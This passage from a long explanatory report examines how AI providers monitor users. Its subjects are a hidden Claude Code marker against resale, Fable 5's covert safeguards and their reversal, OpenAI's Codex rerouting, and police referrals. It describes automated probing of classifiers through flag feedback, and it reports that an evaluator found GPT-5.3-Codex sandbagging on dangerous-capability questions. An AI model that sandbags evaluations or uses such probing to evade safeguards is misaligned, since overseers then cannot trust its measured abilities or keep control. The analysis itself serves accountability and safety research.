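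Anthropic does not allow Chinese companies to use Claude, so Alibaba was banning something Anthropic already prohibited. The two companies were also in a dispute because in June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known extraction campaign against Claude. Alibaba may have been worried about security, but it also had commercial and political reasons to move its staff to its own product.

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, the database alleged that the program could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. It advised users to uninstall or update the program, and accepted that Anthropic had removed the code from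 newer versions.

"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system. The marker sent information out, but it did not give Anthropic any new control over a user's computer. The allegation about location is partly right, since a time zone shows roughly where a computer is. The marker did not contain a name or an account number, but the program could include the user's email address, in plain text, in the same block of background information. The database's mention of identifiers may refer to that address.

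Anthropic replied that users in China were not supposed to have Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). A few days later, *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) named Alibaba's Qoder and tools from ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu as likely to benefit from the warning.

### What the marker may have caught

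Anthropic has published no figures on what the marker detected. Shihipar wrote that the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" and had been "meaning to take this down for a while". The marker had apparently become less useful before anyone exposed it. If so, the program kept collecting data in secret after the team had decided it no longer needed the marker. If users had known about the experiment, they could have asked when it would end.

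The design also limited what Anthropic could learn. Every listed domain produced the same apostrophe, so Anthropic could not tell from a marked request which reseller had forwarded it. A reseller whose address Anthropic had not discovered would usually match nothing, which left the customer's time zone as the only clue. The marker also appeared only in requests generated by Claude Code, which an extraction campaign does not need to use.

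Thereallo judged that any serious adversary could easily make the signal useless, so the marker would mostly punish "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". LegitMichel777 also thought skilled attackers could defeat it. This objection is much stronger once the marker is known. Resellers can then avoid the signal, as they could with any leaked detection rule. Honest customers have no reason to avoid it and may never hear about it, so they make up a larger share of the marked accounts.

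Most resellers probably did not know about the marker before 30 June. Even a signal that works for only three months can be valuable, because the provider keeps what it has learned. A marked account's payment details and network addresses may lead the provider to other accounts. Khilar's timing method needs another detection method to identify a campaign's first accounts, and a marker like this one could do that.

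The time-zone check also had the advantage of relying on the customers' computers, which a reseller does not control. Suppose 20 people in China share one resold account, and each independently has a 10% chance of running an affected version on a computer set to Chinese time. The account then has an 88% chance of sending at least one date with slashes (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). A single such date would prove little, but an account supposedly in Ohio that regularly sends them would deserve a closer look.

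Many of the people found this way would not have been copying Claude. Lawfare reports that the customers of Chinese resellers include students, professors, hobbyists and tech workers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. They break Anthropic's regional rules, but most probably just want a good programming assistant. To catch an AI laboratory, Anthropic would have had to separate the laboratory's traffic from theirs, and the marker could help only if the laboratory's name appeared in the server's address.

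Some of what Anthropic learned must also have gone out of date quickly, since resellers constantly replace accounts. The exposure then helped the resellers, because Thereallo published the decoded list of domains. Any reseller could check whether Anthropic knew its address, and anyone who wanted to buy resold access could use the list to find sellers.

### What disclosure would have cost

Thereallo objected to Anthropic hiding the feature, but not to its looking for resellers, and wrote that the feature was not malicious. Thereallo suggested that the program could send a documented data field instead, or that Anthropic could describe the check in its release notes.

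A documented field would not work well against resellers, who could delete it. But Anthropic could have disclosed the monitoring and kept the detection rule secret. It could have stated in its documentation that, to detect resale and extraction, Claude Code may report the computer's time zone and whether requests pass through certain other servers, without revealing the lists or the altered characters.

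If Anthropic had announced the check, careful resellers would have looked for the signal. They would probably have found it sooner than LegitMichel777 did, because Claude Code runs on the user's own computer. Careless resellers might not have looked, and the announcement might have discouraged some of their customers, which a hidden marker cannot do. Hiding the check's existence gave Anthropic at most three months in which careful resellers did not know to look for it. Outsiders cannot tell how useful those months were without detection figures.

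The secrecy also damaged trust. LegitMichel777 called the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust", and Thereallo wrote that hiding a signal in the prompt "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Claude Code can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and few users have the time or skill to check what it sends, so they depend on Anthropic to describe this accurately.

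Malwarebytes advised concerned developers to inspect the program's requests for hidden characters and to avoid depending on a single AI assistant. It also noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what had happened. Customers could have learned from such an account how many requests the program had marked, whether Anthropic had banned anyone as a result, and whether it had deleted the data.

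Anthropic's reply about unauthorised users in China leaves these questions open for everyone else. If authorised customers in other countries used a gateway, the program also checked their server addresses and time zones. These customers had broken no rule and had no chance to object or choose another product. Whether Anthropic needed their consent to read this data from their computers depends on the law where they live.

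It is hard to tell how many customers cared. Alibaba and the Chinese authorities reacted most strongly, but both had other reasons to discourage people from using an American product. Most Claude Code users kept the official address and never sent a marked request, so any loss of trust among them would have come from reading about the marker.

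## Answers weakened or rerouted without notice

The marker in Claude Code collected information in secret, but nobody has shown that it changed anyone's answers. Three weeks before developers exposed it, Anthropic faced a protest for announcing that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would give weaker answers to certain requests without telling users when this happened. In February, OpenAI had moved some programmers' requests to an older model, at first without a clear notice. Both companies had disclosed their monitoring but hid what they did to individual requests.

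### The fourth safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. Only vetted partners can use Mythos. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

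A fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that runs the first and largest stage of a model's training), systems for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (original card passage, quoted in Willison, 2026).

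Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on or a small part of the model and leaves the rest unchanged, so the provider can apply the change to only some requests.

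These methods can fail visibly. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what Anthropic called "apparent distress". The company found no such increase in the version it launched.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If nearly all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%. The estimate does not separate competitors' requests from false positives.

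Some press reports confused this safeguard with the visible ones. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that suspected distillation requests would "now" fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, but the original card already listed distillation among the visible safeguards. Fortune (2026) wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model if a researcher used it to build an AI, but according to the original card, it would "not fall back to a different model". So a company asking for help with its training software would not have seen the notice shown to a company caught harvesting Claude's answers.

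Anthropic disclosed the practice in Section 1.5 of a 319-page card. That section comes early, starting on page 13 of the revised version, but the launch announcement left the practice out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the announcement listed only the three visible areas and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". A customer who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that Anthropic never weakened an answer without telling the user.

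Critics found Anthropic's policy within hours because the company had written it down, whereas the Claude Code marker stayed secret for about three months. One commenter on the essay noted that Anthropic could have weakened answers without mentioning it anywhere. Another thought that if it had, a whistleblower would have done ten times more harm to the company's reputation.

### The case for hiding it

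Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop a company willing to break it. The safeguard was meant to deny help to such companies. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks but lack similar protections, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was.

Anthropic explained why it kept the restriction secret in a post on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could have a narrower target, which, by Anthropic's account, let it launch quickly "with very few false positives".

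Suppose a competitor writes 20 versions of a forbidden request, and two of them slip past the classifier. If the provider tells users when it has weakened or rerouted an answer, the competitor sees at once which two worked and can send more like them. To prevent this, the provider has to broaden the classifier until it catches all 20, and it will then also catch honest requests that resemble them. If the provider gives no notice, the competitor gets 20 plausible answers and has to work out which are good. When the answers are programs that take days to run, testing them is slow and expensive, so the provider can tolerate the two misses and keep the classifier narrow.

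Automated attacks depend even more than people do on feedback about whether a prompt was flagged. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that found ways past Anthropic's classifiers by repeatedly altering prompts according to whether they had been flagged. Such a method gets much less information if every prompt receives an answer and some answers are slightly worse.

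It is unclear how long this would have delayed a serious competitor. One commenter on the essay thought a Chinese laboratory would need only a few hours to recognise the weakened answers. Another replied that someone who had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with.

The competitor could at least compare Fable's weakened answers with answers from Opus 4.8. If Fable's were worse, the competitor would become suspicious and use the older model. To avoid this, Anthropic would have had to keep the weakened answers about as good as those from Opus, and a visible fallback already provides answers of that quality. Hiding the safeguard would then make it harder to probe, but would not withhold much more help from the competitor.

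The essay's author also asked why, if hidden safeguards work better, Anthropic did not hide the ones for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous. One possible reason is the harm to honest users. A security engineer who asks Fable to check a hospital's software and gets a deliberately incomplete list of weaknesses may leave the hospital open to attack. If Fable refused, the engineer would at least turn to another tool.

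Outsiders could not check the claim of "very few false positives" either. According to the essay, users' reports of false positives made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate, but users can't report errors by a safeguard they don't know about. Anthropic staff could still have reviewed a sample of flagged requests, but customers would have had to trust the result. Customers also might not have noticed if the safeguard later covered other subjects.

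A hidden false positive can also harm a user more than a visible one, so a safeguard with fewer false positives can still do more harm overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 10 requests in a million, and each affected user loses ten hours to a fault they cannot explain, for a total of 100 hours. If a visible safeguard wrongly flags 200 of the same million requests, and each affected user loses 15 minutes switching to another model, the total is 50 hours.

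### The reversal and its price

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described objections from open-source researchers, former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually agree with the company. Some critics also thought the policy would damage the credibility of AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

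Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction but kept it in place. On 10 June, the day after the launch, it told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. On 11 June it revised the card. In a post on X, it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another essay on LessWrong, called the secrecy a serious mistake but the restriction legitimate.

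In Anthropic's apps, users now see which model answered a flagged request. Software that calls Fable through the API gets a refusal with the reason, unless its developer has opted into automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch. The revised card no longer contains the original description, but its list of changes includes the removal, and a later section still says that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

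Making the safeguard visible led to more false positives. Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that users might see more of them while it refined the classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable sooner, and would improve precision later. It had also cited speed as its reason for hiding the original safeguard. With more time, it might have built a classifier that was both visible and precise.

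The revised section gives no share of traffic for the new safeguard, so readers cannot compare it with the original 0.03%. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being moved to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was still good, so the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. A second commenter reported seeing a cybersecurity notice after asking a question about debugging, then opening a new chat, explaining what had happened and getting help from Fable. The notice let an honest user recover in minutes, but someone intending misuse could try the same thing.

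### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) warned that requests with elevated cyber risk "may be automatically routed" to GPT-5.2, an older model, and told developers how to report mistakes. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement the same day about access for security professionals, said that monitoring might affect legitimate work but did not mention rerouting.

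OpenAI expected its cybersecurity monitor to flag innocent people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a reasoning model that then judges how risky it is. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. For the coding model's own responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flagged responses were false positives. Because the examples were borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, these figures don't measure how the monitor did on ordinary traffic, where most cases are easier to judge but real attacks are much rarer.

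A week after the launch, a paying customer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt very different. The customer turned on detailed logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. A later commenter complained that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. Part of the trouble was apparently a bug. Developers who discussed it said that OpenAI had flagged some users by mistake and had since fixed the problem.

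OpenAI seems to have added proper notices only after complaints like these. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, a user quoted what appears to be OpenAI's own text, which promised notifications in every version of Codex "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". By the end of April, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described a notice in the product and the model's name in the logs. One banner that Vaughan quotes mentions flags and slower responses but not a weaker model. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. One user reported a flag during routine work on a program's interface.

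OpenAI's later notices are clearer. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI told users that it had flagged the chat and suggested rephrasing the request if the flag seemed wrong. With GPT-5.6, Codex users can wait for an extra safety check or, in some cases, retry with a weaker model. OpenAI promises Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as users note in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

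| Service | What happened to a flagged request | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answered | The model's name, in detailed logs |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | An extra check, then an answer or a block | A notice, sometimes with the option of a weaker model |
| Fable 5 at launch, frontier development | Fable answered, with its abilities limited | Nothing |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answered | A notice naming the model |

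OpenAI's early rerouting was hidden from anyone who did not read the logs, but it was milder than Anthropic's original plan. Customers got a weaker model whose answers were still meant to help, and they could find out from the logs which model it was. Under Anthropic's plan, a log could have correctly named Fable 5 without showing the change.

### How outsiders can test for an altered model

The simplest check is to read the model's name in a log, but this relies on the provider labeling the model correctly. Outsiders can test the model itself by giving it tasks with known answers, such as finding errors they planted in a program, and comparing its success rate with that of a version they trust.

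To detect a safeguard, testers need tasks on the subjects it affects. If it affects 0.03% of requests, then even failing all of them would lower the model's overall success rate by at most 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice in an average across all subjects. A tester looking for Anthropic's original safeguard would have needed many tasks about pretraining or chip design.

A provider that weakens its answers only slightly is much harder to catch, because the tester needs many more tasks to detect a small difference. Suppose the trusted version solves 80% of the tasks and the altered one solves 60%. The tester needs about 80 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the altered version solves 75%, the tester needs about 1,100 for each.

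Finding a trusted version to compare against is often the hardest part. If anyone can download the model, testers can run their own copy and compare it with the hosted service. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Fable. A partner with access to Mythos 5 could have compared it with Fable, since both are the same underlying model. Other testers could have used results from an earlier date or a second account, but the safeguard was there from the first day, and the second account might have triggered it too.

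A tester can also plant the same kinds of error in two sets of programs, one for pretraining and one for something harmless, such as processing weather data. If Fable finds 80% of the errors in the weather programs and 60% in the pretraining programs, the pretraining programs may be harder. The tester can check this by giving both sets to a different model. If that model does equally well on both, Fable's gap is suspicious.

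Testers can also look for a swapped model without judging the quality of its answers. They ask the same short questions hundreds of times and record how often each answer appears, because two models rarely choose their words with the same frequencies. The statistic Liu and colleagues used to compare batches of queries could also compare batches of answers. Such a test would probably have exposed a switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, but only if OpenAI had rerouted the testers' account.

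None of these tests can show why the answers changed. Providers update their models and software often, and sometimes make them worse by accident. Goldman recalls that, earlier in 2026, developers complained that changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code had degraded its performance. A tester who found a drop in quality could not easily tell a hidden safeguard from such a mistake, and the provider could always blame a bug.

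### Damage to research and safety evaluation

Secretly weakening an AI's answers can lead researchers to false conclusions. Suppose Amara, a doctoral student, is comparing two ways to train a small language model to resist jailbreaks, and asks Fable to write the code for both. The second method changes the pretraining stage, so a classifier flags it, and Fable writes slightly worse code. The second method performs worse, and Amara publishes a result that reflects Anthropic's safeguard rather than the methods themselves. If she had seen a notice, she could have used Opus 4.8 for both, and the comparison would have been fair.

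The safeguard also harms people whose requests don't trigger it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* recounts conversations with the writer's friends in safety research the day after the launch. Almost none could tell whether their work would count as frontier development, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable at all. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic leaves out people who avoid the model and those who use it but spend hours checking good answers for sabotage.

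A notice sent a few weeks late would prevent some of this harm. Amara could still repeat her experiment before publishing, and a competitor could not test thousands of prompts overnight because each result would take a month to arrive. But the notice would come too late for an engineer who had already installed the faulty code.

Safety evaluation is especially vulnerable because evaluators ask about dangerous abilities, including the ability to speed up AI research. A model that does badly may lack the ability or may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its best. According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. A provider's hidden safeguard can cause the same poor performance, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless or that it was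 secretly working against its users.

When fallbacks are visible, evaluators can account for their effect on scores. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that one of Fable's safeguards triggered in 20.9% of the trials, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. This is a likely reason for Fable's lower score. The 20.9% comes from a specialised test, so it doesn't show how often ordinary requests fall back.

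Providers can also give selected evaluators a version of the model with known safeguards. OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute test GPT-5.3-Codex with its monitor attached, and Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of its models. But a university group with an ordinary account has no such arrangement, so if the safeguards are hidden, it cannot tell whether it is testing the model or the provider's changes to it.

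## Openly announced monitoring and reports to the police

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish rules on how long they store conversations and when employees may read them, so their monitoring is disclosed. People have still criticized OpenAI for reading users' chats, and also for not calling the police about a user who later committed a mass killing.

### What the published rules say

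Anthropic stores business customers' Claude Code data for 30 days. It keeps individual subscribers' data for five years if they let Anthropic train on it, and for 30 days if they don't. Flagging a conversation for misuse can override that choice. In 2025, Anthropic's stated limits were two years for a flagged conversation and seven years for the classifier's scores, so a single false positive could extend storage from 30 days to two years.

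Under its 2025 rules for the Gemini app, Google kept conversations for up to three years if a human reviewer had read them, even if the user deleted the originals. It separated these copies from the user's account.

The table compares the four companies. The storage periods for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are from 2025.

| Company | Storage | Who reads flagged conversations | Notice and appeal | Exemptions |
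|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 days for developers' requests | Trained staff | Warnings and error messages; users can appeal | Zero data retention, except for suspected images of child abuse |
| Anthropic | 30 days for business customers, longer after a flag | Approved reviewers | Notices for rerouted requests; users can appeal against bans | Zero data retention, with extra conditions for the most capable models |
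| Google | 55 days for developers' requests, up to three years for reviewed app conversations | Human reviewers | Users can appeal if Google disables their account | Some cloud customers can ask Google not to log prompts |
| Microsoft | Up to 30 days | An AI model, then employees if needed | An email once Microsoft confirms abuse; customers can usually explain | Approved customers can opt out of human review |

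### A suspicious request to OpenAI's cybersecurity models

OpenAI's rules for developers who use its cybersecurity models are more specific than most. Suppose a company called Tamarin sells a tool that 2,000 network engineers use to ask GPT-5.6 Cyber about weaknesses in their own systems. One engineer pastes in code from an attack in progress and asks how to stop it, and OpenAI's monitor flags the request as suspicious.

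If Tamarin is an ordinary customer, the request counts towards a threshold that OpenAI keeps secret. Once Tamarin's traffic passes the threshold, OpenAI can suspend Tamarin's access to the model, and Tamarin's software receives an error with the code `cyber_policy`. If Tamarin has given each engineer a safety identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the engineer responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise all 2,000 engineers may lose access.

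Tamarin can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore its access before the seven-day suspension ends. But OpenAI sets no deadline for its reply, and a successful appeal would be useless to Tamarin if the answer took a week.

If Tamarin has a zero data retention contract, OpenAI can also block individual requests. The error can arrive partway through a streamed answer, which could leave the engineer with incomplete repair instructions. Tamarin's traffic still counts towards a suspension. Zero retention therefore gives customers more privacy but probably also more interruptions, because a single classifier flag is enough to stop a request.

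The error code gives Tamarin individual notice, so nobody there mistakes the block for a technical fault, as some programmers did when OpenAI first rerouted Codex requests. But the engineer sees the notice only if Tamarin's software displays it. An attacker can also learn from the code which request failed. OpenAI evidently accepts this so that honest customers can appeal. It also warns that the system may flag legitimate security research because the company is still adjusting the thresholds.

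OpenAI also uses notices to discourage misuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes warnings for people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. The warning explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated attempts, it may close the account or report the user to the authorities.

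A false positive here means accusing an innocent person of a terrible crime, so accuracy matters more than usual. OpenAI released a new image classifier at the same time. It estimated that the new classifier flags 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old classifier flagged 100 images and 30 were abusive, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 30, so the share of correct flags would rise from 30% to about 58%.

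### Studying use without reading individual chats

Anthropic also has a system called Clio, introduced in December 2024, for learning how people use Claude without having staff read individual conversations. Claude reads each conversation and notes its topic, language and other features. Clio then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and a short description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups with too few people, because a description of two or three users could identify them. After a further privacy check, staff see the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. Clio was 94% accurate in a test of sorting artificial conversations with known topics.

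Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Clio also revealed false positives in Anthropic's classifiers, which had flagged job seekers for including personal details in their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing combat.

Clio doesn't give users complete privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic has used a version that lets authorised staff trace a group of conversations back to particular accounts, although the company said it did not ban anyone automatically because of Clio's results.

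Clio is also unsuited to finding a lone attacker. Its summaries leave out groups that are too small, so they would omit one person's threat against a school, just as they would omit an ordinary user's secret. A provider that wants to catch such threats has to flag individual conversations and then, in most cases, have someone read them.

### OpenAI's announcement in August 2025

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said in an August 2025 blog post that it sends ChatGPT conversations to human reviewers when someone seems to be planning to harm others. The reviewers can inform the police if they find an imminent threat. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The post appeared amid news coverage of violent incidents linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

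Critics objected to the scanning because many people confide in ChatGPT. Some noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued a month earlier that conversations with an AI deserve the same confidentiality as conversations with a therapist.

Others thought OpenAI did too little, and saw its policy of protecting users' privacy in self-harm cases as the problem. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) recalled the case of a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. The chatbot did not encourage her, but it also did not report that she was in danger, which a human therapist would have had to do.

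### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage rules but did not report it to the police, because staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

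According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the account at the time and some recommended telling the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

The monitoring had therefore found the attacker eight months before the attack. The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done next. A ban alone warns a potentially violent person and stops the company from seeing what that person writes in the account, without alerting anyone who could intervene.

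A ban is also easy to get around. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it missed a second account that the shooter used. OpenAI found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then reported it to the police.

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A referral no longer requires that the user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

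At least part of this change came before the shooting. In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago". She did not mention any review of past bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have brought the account back to OpenAI's attention before the attack, although it is unclear when the new criteria took effect.

After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Altman apologised to the town in April.

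Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the killings. The police would have had eight months to act, but by OpenAI's account there was no sign of an imminent attack.

Canadian politicians complained that OpenAI had done too little with what it had read. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, by the law professor Michael Geist, recounts that Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and was disappointed by their answers. The justice minister said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change, and British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when they should contact the police.

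### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, what kinds of threat they concerned or how many led to arrests. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so this is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria have changed the number of referrals.

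OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One described a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June. OpenAI's tip therefore came before the third quarter and was not one of the 200. The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida.

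The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without the chatbot's replies. Those replies can change what a message means. For example, "What should he do to the boy next?" is alarming on its own, but much less so after several pages of the chatbot helping to write a crime novel.

OpenAI publishes more detail about cases in which the authorities contact it first. Its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows it to hand over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The company's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* breaks down the requests it received in the second half of 2025.

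| Type of request | Received | Data disclosed | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data other than content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the first half of 2026, the total rose from 309 to 794. A similar table of OpenAI's own referrals could show how many led to a police visit, an arrest or no action, without naming anyone or revealing a detection rule.

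OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ended automatically. OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful enough to include.

OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material instead go to the American clearing house, which reviews them before sending them to the police, as OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains. Several reports can concern the same user, so the number of reports is not the number of suspects. A clearing house for threats of violence could similarly compare referrals from different companies and identify companies that send too many weak ones, though the extra review would delay urgent referrals.

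### Anthropic's tips to the police

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is broader than OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk to others, since it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. But Anthropic's policy only describes what the company may do. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company does not explain who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

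Three cases became public between August and December 2026.

| Place | What the user told Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | That he had bought a rifle and was targeting Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic banned him and told the police; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Lee County, Florida | That she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had a new gun | Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge |
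| Namyangju, South Korea | That he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight | Police visited his home and found no explosives |

All three users stated a threat outright, so these cases were easier to detect than one like Tumbler Ridge, where staff saw no imminent plan. It was much harder to judge whether the users meant what they wrote. The man in San Francisco told a newspaper he had been joking. The woman in Florida said she used AI like a "diary". *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that the man in South Korea was angry about one of Claude's answers and told the police he had been swearing at it as a joke.

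The South Korean police ended their visit after finding no danger, but a special operations unit had been on standby outside. *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* (林 and 杨, 2026) reports that the police were still considering whether they could punish a threat made only to a chatbot. In Florida, a written threat of a mass shooting can itself be a crime, so the charge does not show that the woman was preparing an attack.

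Referrals may also be too slow to stop an attack that is hours away. The man in San Francisco wrote his message on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning. In the South Korean case, Anthropic informed the FBI immediately, but the information had to pass through two countries' police forces, and officers reached the man's home eight days after the threat.

Two of the three threats were against Anthropic. The company has good reason to take these seriously, as Brinsa notes that security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a company might report threats against its own staff more readily than similar threats against strangers. Three cases are too few to show whether Anthropic does this, and they are not a random sample, because outsiders usually hear of a referral only when the police or a reporter publicises it.

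Announcing the monitoring prevents the harm of extraction if it persuades a reseller to stop collecting Claude's answers, but a violent person who stops confiding in a chatbot because of the announcement may still continue with their plan, and the provider no longer has any evidence of it. An absence of threats in the provider's logs would therefore not show that the announcement had deterred violence.

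### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

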